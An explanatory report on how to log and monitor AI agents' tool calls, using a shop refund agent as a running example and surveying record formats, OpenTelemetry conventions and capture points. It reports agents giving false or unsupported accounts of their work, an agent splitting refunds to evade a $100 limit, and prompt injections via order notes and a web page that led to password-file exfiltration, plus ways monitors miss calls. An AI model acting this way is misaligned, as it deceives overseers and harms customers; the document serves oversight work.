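# Logging and monitoring the tool calls of AI agents

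## What a tool call is and what logging one means

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools to act on other systems. A tool may search a database, edit a file, run a command, send a message or make a payment. Each use of a tool is a tool call. The model writes a structured request, and software outside the model carries it out and returns the result. Logging tool calls means writing a log entry for each one, so that someone can later establish what the agent did and in what order.

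Companies have long logged ordinary software, but logging matters more for agents. An engineer can read an ordinary program's code to see which step follows which. An agent's next step depends on what the model generates from the conversation so far, so nobody can work out from the code alone what the agent did.

### One refund from start to end

For example, a customer-service agent at an online shop has three tools: one reads customer accounts, one issues refunds and one sends email. A customer writes that the shop has charged her twice for a $40 order.

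The harness, which is the program that runs the model, sends the model her message and a description of each tool and the arguments it takes. The model first calls the account tool, and the result shows two charges of $40. The model then writes a request for a refund. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* specifies that a request from one of the company's Claude models contains an identifier unique to that call, the name of the tool, and the arguments, which here are an account number, an order number and an amount. No money has moved yet, because the model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it.

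The harness reads the request. It can check that the arguments have the right form, that the account belongs to the customer in the conversation, and that the amount is under the shop's limit for automatic refunds, say $100. If the request passes, the harness sends it to the payment system, which either moves the money and returns a reference number or returns an error. The harness adds that reply to the model's context (the text the model receives as input) with the original request's identifier, so that the two can be matched. The model might then call the email tool to send a confirmation. The loop ends when the model writes a message that contains no tool call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same flow.

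The model's only information about the refund is the text that the harness returns. It receives the tool's description and the result of the call, but never the code behind the tool. Suppose the payment system completes the $40 refund but the connection drops before its reply arrives. The harness reports a network error, the model tries again, and the customer receives $80. The model's closing message mentions one refund of $40, which is wrong but reasonable given the text it received.

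*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the developer, who builds the model or the agent; the deployer, who runs it and offers it to others; the user, who gives it instructions; and the tool provider. Here the shop is the deployer, the customer is the user, and the payment company is a tool provider. The deployer can in principle see everything that goes into and comes out of the agent, whereas a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. Understanding the double refund would take both logs, because the shop's would show an error followed by a success, while the payment company's would show two successful refunds and nothing about the conversation that led to them.

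### Logging, monitoring and blocking

People often use "monitoring" loosely for three separate activities that involve watching an agent. Logging is keeping a record. Monitoring, in the narrower sense, is reading records, live or later, to look for trouble; the monitor can be a fixed rule, another model or a person. Blocking is stopping a call before it takes effect. The harness is logging when it stores the refund request and its result. A rule that alerts a supervisor once the agent has issued ten refunds in an hour is a monitor, and the $100 limit is an example of blocking.

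A deployer can have any of these without the others. Chan and colleagues compare live monitoring to a messaging service's filter, which can delete a harmful message without keeping a copy of the chat. They found cloud providers that offered some business customers language models without logging but still monitored for abuse in real time, although Google's version did keep logs for 72 hours. A deployer can also store every call for a year and never review any of them.

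*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test for customer-service agents that includes all of these. Its software records messages, tool calls, results and confirmations in an append-only file, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The records of one run, in order, form a trace. The software also blocks actions. By default, the agent can only draft a business action, such as a dispute over a card payment, and the software submits the draft only if the customer has confirmed it and the details match. After the run, fixed rules and a language model check the trace for breaches of procedure.

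In the opinion piece *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) respond to the objection that companies should confine agents rather than watch them. They argue that confinement only helps against failures that somebody predicted. For example, a $100 limit stops a $500 refund but not forty $99 refunds to one account, unless somebody anticipated that too. This is true, but a monitor that runs on fixed rules has the same weakness. Stored records avoid it because an investigator can search them with questions nobody had thought of when the agent ran.

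However, Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients to argue that storing and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost too much, though they give no figure. Any deployer that keeps logs still has to decide which calls to record, in how much detail, for how long and for whom, and the rules it uses to decide are its logging policy.

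### Why the final answer is not enough

The simplest log would keep only the agent's closing message, which may be false. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go wrong without any attacker, gives the example of an email tool that returns a failure while the agent tells the user that the email went out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point with a flight-booking agent, which can announce a booking but has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

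Evidence on how often this happens comes from coding agents. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, took a random sample of real sessions between developers and agents and compared 435 of the agents' reports with the records of the work. In 162 reports, or 37.24%, they found at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. A single claim that went further than the evidence was enough for a report to count, so this is not the share of reports that were untrue. The rate may be higher or lower for customer-service agents. In a separate set of 339 claims, drawn from cases where an agent backed down after a user's challenge, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. One agent reported that it had fixed a database whose tables were missing, but its new routine discarded every instruction meant to create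 them. The user found out after restarting the server and getting the same errors.

An agent's closing message can also be true but omit something important. Yu and colleagues describe two agents that file the same dispute for a bank customer, but only one gives her a notice that a US regulation on electronic payments requires in her case. The filed disputes are identical, and the difference appears only in the trace. Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 simulated tasks, for a total of 840 runs. The agent reached the right final state in 69.3% of the runs, but it did so while following the required process in only 13.8%. About four in five of the runs that reached the right state therefore failed on process. A single failed check, however minor, failed the run, and Yu and colleagues do not claim that a failed check amounts to a breach of the law. But even if half of these process failures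 were trivial, about two in five of the runs that reached the right state would still have a nontrivial failure.

A benchmark score can also make an agent look worse than it is. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) analyzed the logs of an airline customer-service benchmark. They concluded that its consistency score, the chance that an agent succeeds in all five attempts, had understated what the agent could do by nearly 50%. They also found failures that the pass-or-fail scores had hidden and that are likely to matter in real use.

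A trace can record what the payment system returned, but not whether $40 arrived in the customer's account. Somebody has to check the payment system to find that out.

### From reading to acting

A customer-service agent that can only read accounts may give a customer wrong information. If it can also issue refunds, its mistakes can cost money. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes the general shift from "copilots", which produce content on request, to "autopilots", which take actions themselves. In March 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen, an agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

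To show how fast the change has been, Srikumar and Nguyen also cite a rise in the share of "action" tools from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The figures come from Stein (2026), *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside systems, and used a language model to sort them into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 of the model's labels, and they agreed with 81%.

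The 27% and the 65% are shares of monthly downloads. Stein counted installations and did not observe calls, although the abstract refers to "total usage". Stein had download figures for 3,854 of the 19,388 MCP servers, the small programs in which developers bundle tools. The method treats one download of a server as one use of every tool in it, so a server with ten action tools and ten reading tools adds equally to both counts, regardless of which tools agents later call. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers try out rather than what runs in daily business. A chart caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives the starting share as 24% rather than 27%.

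Despite all this, the trend holds, and it is even steeper among tools from registered companies (21% to 71%). Stein attributes the trend mainly to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of MCP servers that can make payments also rose, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The study cannot show that 65% of tool calls are actions, and it provides little evidence about agents like the shop's. Tools for business management, finance and customer service made up 18% of those Stein found but only 4% of downloads, and a refund tool that a shop builds for its own use would not appear in the data.

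### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Writing in 2024, before most of this growth, Chan and colleagues wanted "visibility", which they defined as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They described three ways to get this information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output that indicates an agent produced it, and possibly which one. For the refund request, it could be a line in the header of the message to the payment company. The company could then tell the agent's refunds from those of a human clerk, or refuse requests from agents that lack some guarantee of security.

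Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens and can lead to an intervention, such as a pause until the user approves. Chan and colleagues think it works best for clear rules, such as those against using forbidden tools, leaking sensitive data or exceeding usage caps. It can catch only what a monitor can recognise immediately. They include both alerting a reviewer and stopping an action in this category, but the two are better treated separately because a false alert wastes a reviewer's time, while wrongly blocking a refund harms the customer.

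Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. Both the deployer and the tool provider can keep them. They are the measure best suited to harms that emerge slowly. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that hires staff for a company over a long period. Its bias might show only when somebody compares many decisions, or many companies.

The measures depend on one another. A log that doesn't identify the agent is of little use for assigning responsibility, and patterns that investigators find in old logs can become rules for live monitors. Chan and colleagues did not urge immediate adoption of the measures, partly because detailed logs threaten users' privacy and give power to whoever holds them. They treated the amount of detail to log as a design decision and did not settle it.

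For the shop, that decision involves four questions: what the log records about each call, when it should record more detail for a particular agent or kind of action, who decides, and whether the agent can affect how closely the shop watches it.

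## What a record of a tool call contains

At a minimum, a record of a tool call gives the name of the tool and the time of the call. That is enough to count the shop's refunds, but not to find out who received the money, whether the agent had permission to send it, or which check should have stopped it. A full record of the $40 refund, with made-up names and numbers, could look like this:

```
started            2026-10-05 14:03:11.204 UTC
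ended              2026-10-05 14:03:11.951 UTC
trace              run-7f31
record             call-03
parent             agent-run-01
agent              customer-service agent, version 4.2
model              example-model, release 2026-08-14
on behalf of       customer 20817, signed in
delegated by       the shop, refunds team
credential         refund-key-12
credential scope   issue refunds on any account, up to $1,000
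tool               issue_refund
arguments          account 20817, order 5526, amount $40.00
policy decision    allowed
rule matched       automatic-refund-limit ($100), version 9
human approval     not required
result             refunded, reference RF-88213
error              none
```

### Times, identifiers and versions

The start and end times show the sequence of the calls. An agent that refunds a purchase before looking it up makes the same calls as one that looks it up first, and a reader can distinguish the two only by the times.

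The trace identifier is the same on every record from one run, so a single search returns the account lookup, the refund and the email together. The parent identifier points to the operation the call was part of, here the agent's run. If the agent had passed the refund to a second agent, the parent would be the second agent's run, and an investigator could follow the parent identifiers back to the customer's original message.

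When an agent retries a refund after a network error, the model writes a new request with a new identifier, so a double refund appears in the log as two seemingly unrelated calls. The order number in the arguments shows that both calls were for the same order.

The versions help identify which other runs a fault may have affected. The record needs one for the agent and one for the model because either can change alone, as when the shop rewrites the agent's instructions or the developer updates the model. If wrong refunds begin on a Tuesday, the two fields show whether either version changed at the same time.

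### Arguments, results and errors

The arguments show what the agent asked for. An investigator needs the arguments that the payment system received, because a harness may fill in or correct a value, such as the account number, after the model writes the call. If that happens, a log of only what the model wrote will differ from the request that was carried out.

The result shows what the call returned to the model, which helps investigators tell the agent's mistakes from the tool's. In the double refund, the first request returned a network error. Without that result in the record, the second request would look reckless.

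Failed calls belong in the log for the same reason. If the shop logged only successful calls, its log would not explain why the payment company had one more refund on file than the shop did.

### On whose authority the agent acted

Four lines of the record deal with authority. The customer asked for the refund, but the money belongs to the shop, so the shop has to give permission to pay it. The credential is the key the payment company checks before it moves any money, and its scope is everything the key allows. The log should hold the name of the key and never the key itself, because otherwise anyone who could read the log could issue refunds.

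In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) sort the parties to a tool call into five layers: the human user, the deployer, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool. For each call, they want to know whose authority the agent is using, for what task, and through which chain of delegation. They point out that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a particular request.

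For example, refund-key-12 works on every account. If a customer signed in to account 31550 persuades the agent to refund an order on a friend's account, 20817, the payment company receives a valid key and an ordinary amount, and it pays. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority for someone who has no right to it. The "on behalf of" line shows the mismatch between the two account numbers, and a monitor could search for every similar case. Without that line, the record would be identical to that of a legitimate refund.

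The credential fields matter most after something has gone wrong. If the agent issues a $500 refund, the scope shows that the key allowed it, so the shop's $100 rule was the only limit. Without the credential's name, an investigator could not tell whether the agent used its usual key or a supervisor's, and the shop would not know which key to cancel.

If the customer-service agent hands refunds to a payments agent, the payments agent's record should name everyone in the chain, not only the agent that called it. According to Surapani and colleagues, authority in a well-designed system can only shrink as it passes down. An investigator who has the permissions at each step can check this, since a sub-agent with wider permissions than its parent is a sign of a fault.

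Even a complete set of these fields does not show where an instruction came from. Surapani and colleagues treat this separately, because a tool can return text that the model then follows. For example, someone might write "refund this order in full" in an order's delivery notes, which the account tool would return to the model. Every authority field for the refund looks normal, because the right customer is signed in, the key is valid and the amount is under the limit. The evidence is in the result of the account lookup, if the shop kept it.

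### Policy decisions, approvals and denied calls

The policy decision shows whether the shop's rules allowed a call, and the matched rule shows why. If both are missing, an investigator looking at a $40 refund can't tell whether the limit check approved it or never ran. If the check never ran, a $400 refund could also go through, because the agent's key allows it. The record includes the rule's version because limits change, and a $90 refund that exceeds today's limit may have been allowed in March.

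When a refund needs a person's approval, the record should include the person's name, the time, and the exact arguments the person saw. Otherwise a supervisor might approve $140 while the agent sends $410, and the log would show only that the refund was approved. The confirmation check in Yu and colleagues' benchmark guards against this.

Denied calls are worth storing even though they move no money. If an agent is denied a $500 refund and then issues five refunds of $100, it may be getting around the limit, but a log without the denial would show only the five smaller refunds. Denials also help the shop judge its rules. Forty in a day may mean that somebody is attacking the agent, or that the limit is too low for what the shop now sells. If the shop ever has to prove that its limit works, it can use the denials as evidence.

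### The OpenTelemetry conventions

A deployer can use an existing format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common names and structures for the data software produces about its own operation. Its conventions for generative AI cover tool calls.

The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end, an identifier and a list of named attributes. Spans can have parents, so the spans of one run form a tree. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives the example of a coding assistant, whose tree has an "invoke_agent" span for the whole run at the top and, below it, a "chat" span for each call to the model and an "execute_tool" span for each tool call. The refund conversation would have one invoke_agent span, three execute_tool spans (for the lookup, the refund and the email) and four chat spans, because the model runs once before each tool call and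 once more to write its closing message.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the attributes of an execute_tool span. The April 2026 version had these:

| Requirement | Attribute | Value for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Required | `gen_ai.operation.name` | execute_tool |
| Required if the call ends in an error | `error.type` | timeout |
| Recommended | `gen_ai.tool.name` | issue_refund |
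| Recommended if available | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call-03 |
| Recommended if available | `gen_ai.tool.type` | function |
| Recommended if available | `gen_ai.tool.description` | Refund an order |
| Opt-in | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | account, order, amount |
| Opt-in | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | refunded, RF-88213 |

An opt-in attribute appears only if the deployer turns it on. With the default settings, the log of the $40 refund would show that issue_refund ran for about 0.7 seconds without an error, but not the account or the amount. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default because it is often sensitive and large. For production systems, it recommends storing content separately, with a reference on the span. The defaults are enough to find out why an agent is slow, but an investigator could see where the money went only if the shop had changed them before the refund.

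The table has no row for the agent or the model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* puts the agent's identifier, name and version on the invoke_agent span, along with the model and the conversation identifier, when they are available. An investigator has to follow the parent link from the refund's span to find out which agent issued the refund, and can't identify the agent this way if the agent span is missing.

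The lack of authority fields is a bigger gap. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, its list of attributes for generative AI, has none for permissions, credentials, delegations or approvals. A shop and a payment company can each add their own attributes, but they will probably choose different names.

An execute_tool span also fits denied calls poorly, because it describes a tool's execution and a refund that the harness refuses never executes. The chat span may still show that the model stopped to call a tool, so a careful reader could notice that no tool span follows. But the request itself would be in the model's output messages, which are also opt-in.

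Contributors have proposed remedies on GitHub. One would add a field for the decision of a threat-detection layer, with the values "allow", "block", "warn" and "ask", where "ask" covers human approval. This field might not suit a plain business rule such as the $100 limit. Another proposal describes an event for actions that a system considered and deliberately did not carry out, on the grounds that auditors often need proof of this and no standard event exists for it. A design for gateways in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, also includes attributes for permission checks.

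The names in these conventions are likely to change. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of an execute_tool span's name. OpenTelemetry also tells existing software that follows version 1.36 or earlier not to switch by default. As a result, two products that follow the conventions can use different names for the same thing, and a search for one name will miss records that use the other.

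The conventions also moved in 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI and warns that the project no longer maintains the old page. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, dates the new repository to 5 May 2026. In August, TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, described its contents as still in "Development", the project's label for conventions that are not yet stable. Readers can check the new repository for current attribute names and to see whether any of the missing fields now exist.

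### What research systems record

Permissions are often missing from experimental logging systems as well. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Most of these are about organising or analysing existing logs. The survey's findings about what agents' logs contain rest mainly on the 16 studies in its table comparing ways of producing logs.

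Wang and colleagues compare the 16 on ten criteria, which they group under where, what and how:

- Where a system observes the agent: across a whole run, at each call to a model or tool, or in the communication between agents and other components.
- What it keeps: the context of the run, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions.
- How it captures the data: with code built into the agent's software, or by intercepting traffic at a boundary outside it.

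Under these definitions, a system that stores only identifiers, times and status does not count as recording inputs and results, so a default OpenTelemetry span would not qualify. An agent's identity counts as permission information only if the log also contains the permission that determined whether the action could go ahead.

Wang and colleagues found that these systems commonly record individual model and tool calls but are less consistent in recording the links between agents and components. Records of the two ends of an exchange need a shared identifier so that they can be matched. Suppose the shop's customer-service agent asks a payments agent for a $40 refund. One log shows a request going out, and the other shows a request coming in. If the shop handles hundreds of $40 refunds a day, nobody can tell without a shared identifier which customer's message led to which payment.

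The survey's second finding is that records commonly include inputs, results, measurements and context, while fewer systems record reasoning or permissions. The survey names three of the 16 as examples of recording permissions and two as examples of recording reasoning, so the full counts may be higher. But one of the three, by Kaptein and colleagues, records execution paths and agent identities to check them against a policy, which is close to what the survey's definition excludes.

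Their explanation is that software can observe operations directly, while someone has to deliberately expose reasoning or attach permissions. This fits the shop, whose harness handles both the amount and the reply when it makes a refund call. Most of the 16 systems capture their records from a similar position inside the agent's software. The scope of the key, by contrast, may be stored only in the payment company's settings. If the shop does not copy it into the record at the time of the call, an investigator can only look up the current scope, which may be different.

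Wang and colleagues surveyed mainly research papers and left out industrial documentation that lacked enough technical and empirical detail, so their survey is not evidence of what companies log in practice. A bank with a long history of audits, for example, may well record permissions more carefully than a research prototype does.

Wang and colleagues also warn that logs with the same structure may not mean the same thing. Two agents using a shared format could both write "refunded" in the same field, one when the payment company accepts the request and the other only when the money reaches the customer.

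### Recorded reasoning

Many models write intermediate text before they act, and the harness can log this text if the developer exposes it. AgentTrace, one of the systems in the survey, stores it next to the agent's operations. A design by Vispute and colleagues divides each step into intent, observation, inference, evidence and changes of plan. OpenTelemetry's list has an attribute for the number of reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model processes) but none specifically for the reasoning text, so a log can record that the model produced 900 tokens of reasoning without including the text.

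Reasoning is most useful when the same actions have two explanations. Suppose the agent issues two refunds of $99 on one order. The customer may have returned two $99 items, or the agent may have split a $198 refund to stay under the $100 limit. The arguments, results and policy decisions would be the same in both cases, so the shop could only learn that the agent split the refund from reasoning such as "the limit is $100, so I will send this in two parts".

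A model's recorded reasoning is weaker evidence than the record of an action. When an agent issues a refund, the harness sends a request and the payment system replies, and the shop can check both against the payment company's own log. The shop has no outside record to check the reasoning against, because the model generates it and no tool executes it. The loop continues even if the reasoning is wrong or leaves something out. An agent can write that it will check the order history and then issue the refund without checking, which the shop can detect from the missing lookup in the trace. Yang and colleagues studied agents' reports rather than their reasoning, but they found false and unsupported claims, which is a reason not to trust a model's account of its own work without checking it.

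Logged reasoning is therefore better for raising a suspicion than for removing one. If an agent writes that it is splitting a refund to stay under a limit, that is a good reason to check its other refunds. If it writes that the customer returned two items, the shop still has to check whether two items came back. The limit may have influenced the agent even if the log doesn't mention it.

When an agent's reasoning is not available, some tools generate a plausible reconstruction. Watson, which Wang and colleagues class with methods for organising logs, uses a language model to do this from the agent's inputs and outputs. The result may help an engineer find a bug. But the agent never produced that text, and if it is logged without a label, a later reader could mistake another model's guess for the agent's own reasoning.

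## Where in the system the record is made

The request for the $40 refund passes through several pieces of software between the model and the payment company, and any of them can record it. The company that runs the model sends the request, the harness receives it, a gateway may forward it, and the payment company's server carries it out. The operating system of the shop's machine handles the traffic throughout. Built-in capture is recording by code inside the harness or the agent framework. Boundary capture is recording from outside the agent, at a gateway, tool, network or operating-system interface.

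### The model provider's servers

Most deployers reach a model over the internet, through the company that runs it (the provider). The provider receives the full context with each request and returns whatever the model generates, so it can store the refund request exactly as the model wrote it, before the harness fills in or corrects anything. It can also store the payment company's reply, because the harness adds it to the context for the model's next turn.

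However, the provider has only text, so if the harness blocks the refund or changes the amount, the provider learns of it only if the harness reports it to the model. The provider also decides how long to keep its copy and whether the shop can have it. A shop that runs a model on its own machines can keep this log itself.

A provider's copy is most useful as a check on the harness. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents in a sandbox that kept its own log of the traffic between harness and model. For 84 of the runs, they compared this log with the provider's stored copy of every call, and the two matched byte for byte.

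### The harness

The harness has the most context of any capture point, including which customer signed in, what the model wrote, which rule allowed the refund and what the tool returned. The deployer controls the harness, although many deployers rely on logging code that came with a framework.

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes an example of built-in capture, a Python package that replaces each public method of an agent with a wrapper. The wrapper logs a start event with a summary of the arguments, runs the original method, and then logs either a completion event or an error. If the model's reply contains a marked reasoning passage, the wrapper logs that separately. The package also uses OpenTelemetry's ready-made patches for common Python libraries to record web requests and database queries. All these records share a trace identifier, so the refund call and the web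 request to the payment company would appear in the same tree.

AlSayyad and colleagues explain that a successful call usually produces two events, which the package exports in batches. They claim "minimal overhead" but report no measurements of time or storage. The patches work only inside the program that loads them, so if the agent starts a separate program, AgentTrace records the start but not what that program does next.

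A harness can also omit events from its own log. Dai and colleagues found this in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness for coding that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent several calls in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and each of the resulting records looked complete.

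The fault was mostly confined to SWE-agent. Of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's. But a deployer using another harness would have trouble finding out whether it had the same fault. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the other partial credit.

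### A gateway between agent and tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent's side runs an MCP client, which sends the name of a tool and its arguments to an MCP server. The server carries out the request, for example by querying a database, and returns the result. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of identity in MCP systems, points out that the database receives instructions only from the MCP server. The database checks the server's identity and has no information about which agent made the request.

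*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no audit trail by default, so somebody has to add one.

An MCP gateway is a convenient place to record tool calls. *GatewayBench* (2026), which tests seven of them, describes the gateway as a single endpoint between an agent and all of its MCP servers. Some gateways give the agent a list of every available tool, while others let it search for tools and can also log those searches. A gateway can record calls from many agents in one format, and a security team can run it separately from the team that builds the agents. But it has no access to the conversation behind a call unless the harness sends it. It also misses any call that doesn't pass through it, including calls to tools built into the harness.

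AgentWall is a gateway of this kind for agents on a developer's own computer. It checks each proposed call against written rules and then allows it, denies it or asks the user. Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, ran 14 tests, and AgentWall made the expected decision in 13. In the other, it blocked the deletion of a temporary folder when it should have asked the user. One test sent 35 commands in under a minute against a limit of 30. The log contained all 50 decisions from the session, including the 30 commands allowed and the five refused.

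The 50 out of 50 result came from a test script that sent calls straight to AgentWall. No agent took part, so no call could have bypassed it. The test shows that AgentWall logs the decisions it makes, but it did not measure what share of a real agent's actions would reach AgentWall. Aravind acknowledges that the protection weakens if an agent can act outside the path that AgentWall monitors.

Aravind's average delay of 0.198 milliseconds also covers only the time to reach a decision. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller figure for Aegis, another tool that checks calls before they run. Extracting the arguments, sending them to Aegis and evaluating them took a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls. A customer would not notice either delay, since a model typically takes at least a second to respond.

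### The tool's own server

The payment company's log is the best evidence of which refund requests reached it. It includes requests from scripts and human clerks as well as from the agent, whatever route they took. It leaves out requests that the shop refused to send, and the reasons for any refund. The payment company controls the log, so the shop may have to ask for a copy.

Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* documents this kind of capture in the security company's MCP server. Logging is off by default. Once a deployer turns it on, the server writes one line for each call with the tool's name and arguments, and another with the duration and either a short result summary or an error. The server hides any argument whose name contains "password", "secret", "token", "key" or "credential", and it never logs the full response.

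Zscaler suggests using these logs to prove what was called during an agent session, but the sample lines don't include an agent, user, task or call identifier. If two agents called the same tool at the same moment, an investigator could not tell which agent made which call or which result belonged to which request.

### The operating system and the network

Programs have to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start other programs, open files or connect to a network. On Linux, a facility called eBPF lets an administrator attach small programs to these events to record them without relying on the agent's code.

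AgentSight uses eBPF to collect two streams of data. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, explain that the first is the agent's conversation with the model, which AgentSight reads inside the encryption software, where the text is still unencrypted. The second consists of kernel events, such as a program starting or a file opening. AgentSight links the streams in three ways:

- It follows the family tree of processes, so an action by a program that the agent started counts as the agent's.
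- It looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply from the model.
- It matches text, such as a filename that appears both in the reply and in a kernel event.

A second language model then checks the combined trace for anything suspicious. In one demonstration, a coding agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent the machine's password file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack.

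Zheng and colleagues timed one coding agent on three tasks, with three runs of each task with AgentSight and three without:

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%, which is the basis for the paper's claim of less than 3%. These figures are rough, because the slowdown in writing code was only 1.1 seconds and a model's response time could easily vary by that much between runs. The paper does not report how much response times varied.

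Whoever administers the machine controls this kind of capture. It does not record what happens on other machines, such as the payment company's. Recording on the network reveals even less, because most traffic is encrypted, so a network device can usually log only the addresses, times and amounts of data.

### One script and fifty database writes

Suppose the shop gives its agent a fourth tool, which runs scripts. A manager asks the agent to mark fifty delayed orders as eligible for a refund. The agent writes a script that reads the order numbers from a file and updates each order in the shop's database. The five capture points would record this differently:

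| Capture point | Who controls it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The provider | The text of the script, and the output "50 orders updated" |
| Harness | The shop's agent team | One tool call, with the agent, the manager, the script and its output |
| MCP gateway | The shop's security team | One tool call if the script tool is behind the gateway, otherwise nothing |
| Database server | The shop's database team | Fifty writes, each with an order number and a database account |
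| Operating system | The machine's administrator | The script starting, opening the file and connecting to the database |

The harness's record is accurate, but it doesn't show which orders changed. The script refers only to "every order in delayed.csv", and somebody may have edited that file since. A bug could also make the script update the wrong fifty orders and still print "50 orders updated".

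The database log has all fifty order numbers, but the script logged in as "shop-app", an account that the website and the staff's software also use. In a busy hour there could be thousands of writes under that name, and nothing would mark fifty of them as the agent's. The underlying problem, as Surapani and colleagues describe it, is that the actor that chooses an action, the user who asked for it, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. Here the agent chose the writes, the manager asked for them, the script's environment held the credential, and the database received them.

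Moving the log outside the agent does not by itself add detail. The gateway records one call at most. Zheng and colleagues describe AgentSight as tracking events such as program starts, opened files and network connections, so it might show a single connection to the database rather than fifty writes. To record each write, the shop has to log at the database or at a component that reads database commands.

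### Joining the records

A shared identifier can connect the one command to the fifty writes. The harness gives the run an identifier, such as run-7f31, and passes it to the script. The script attaches it to every write, and the database logs it. An investigator who searches both logs for run-7f31 finds the manager's request, the script and all fifty order numbers.

This works only if the script, which the model wrote, attaches the identifier. A safer method is for the shop to create a temporary database account for each run. The database logs the account whatever the script contains, so the writes remain traceable to the run.

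Adding identifiers later can be a lot of work. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a regulated financial deployment whose MCP tools had no field for a case or session, so the developers had to change the interface of every tool to add a case number. The paper concludes that developers need to plan for identifiers before they build the tools. *SMCP* (2026), a proposal for a more secure version of MCP, would put identifiers for the task, session and chain of calls in each log entry.

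Without a shared identifier, software has to infer the connection. AgentSight could link the script to the agent because the harness started the script. It would have more trouble if the script only saved a list of orders and a nightly job made the changes hours later, because the agent did not start that job.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents an eBPF system built for this situation. The system marks the agent's processes, any file they write, and any process that later reads one of those files. In a controlled test, it reconstructed a chain of this kind that was missing from the application's own trace. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. But the mark shows only that a process read the agent's file, so the nightly job would carry the mark even if it ignored the file's contents. The system also is not designed to determine why the agent acted, which Cui and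 colleagues leave to systems such as AgentSight.

Wang and colleagues found in their survey that few research systems combine built-in and boundary capture. Most of the surveyed systems use built-in capture, which provides context but depends on the agent's software. The survey cites four systems that use boundary capture and lists only two of them as combining it with information from inside the agent. These are Agent-Sentry, which intercepts sensitive tool calls before they run, and the design by Vispute and colleagues. An organization that wants both kinds of record will probably have to connect them itself.

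### Measuring coverage

Coverage is the share of an agent's tool calls that the log records. Nian and colleagues define a similar measure, the action coverage rate, as the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record. They distinguish it from record fidelity, the share of required fields kept for each recorded action. A log that has the tool name for every call but no arguments has full coverage and poor fidelity.

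Coverage depends on what counts as a call. In the script example, the harness recorded the only tool call but none of the database writes, so its coverage is 100% if we count tool calls and zero if we count database writes. A vendor that claims to log every action should therefore specify what it counts as an action.

It is also hard to know how many calls the agent made, because a log contains no trace of a call that was never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no test using only the log can establish that it is complete. Suppose the log contains three emails. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may have sent a fourth and left it out, and the log would be the same either way. A digital signature doesn't help, because it protects existing entries and cannot reveal one that was never written.

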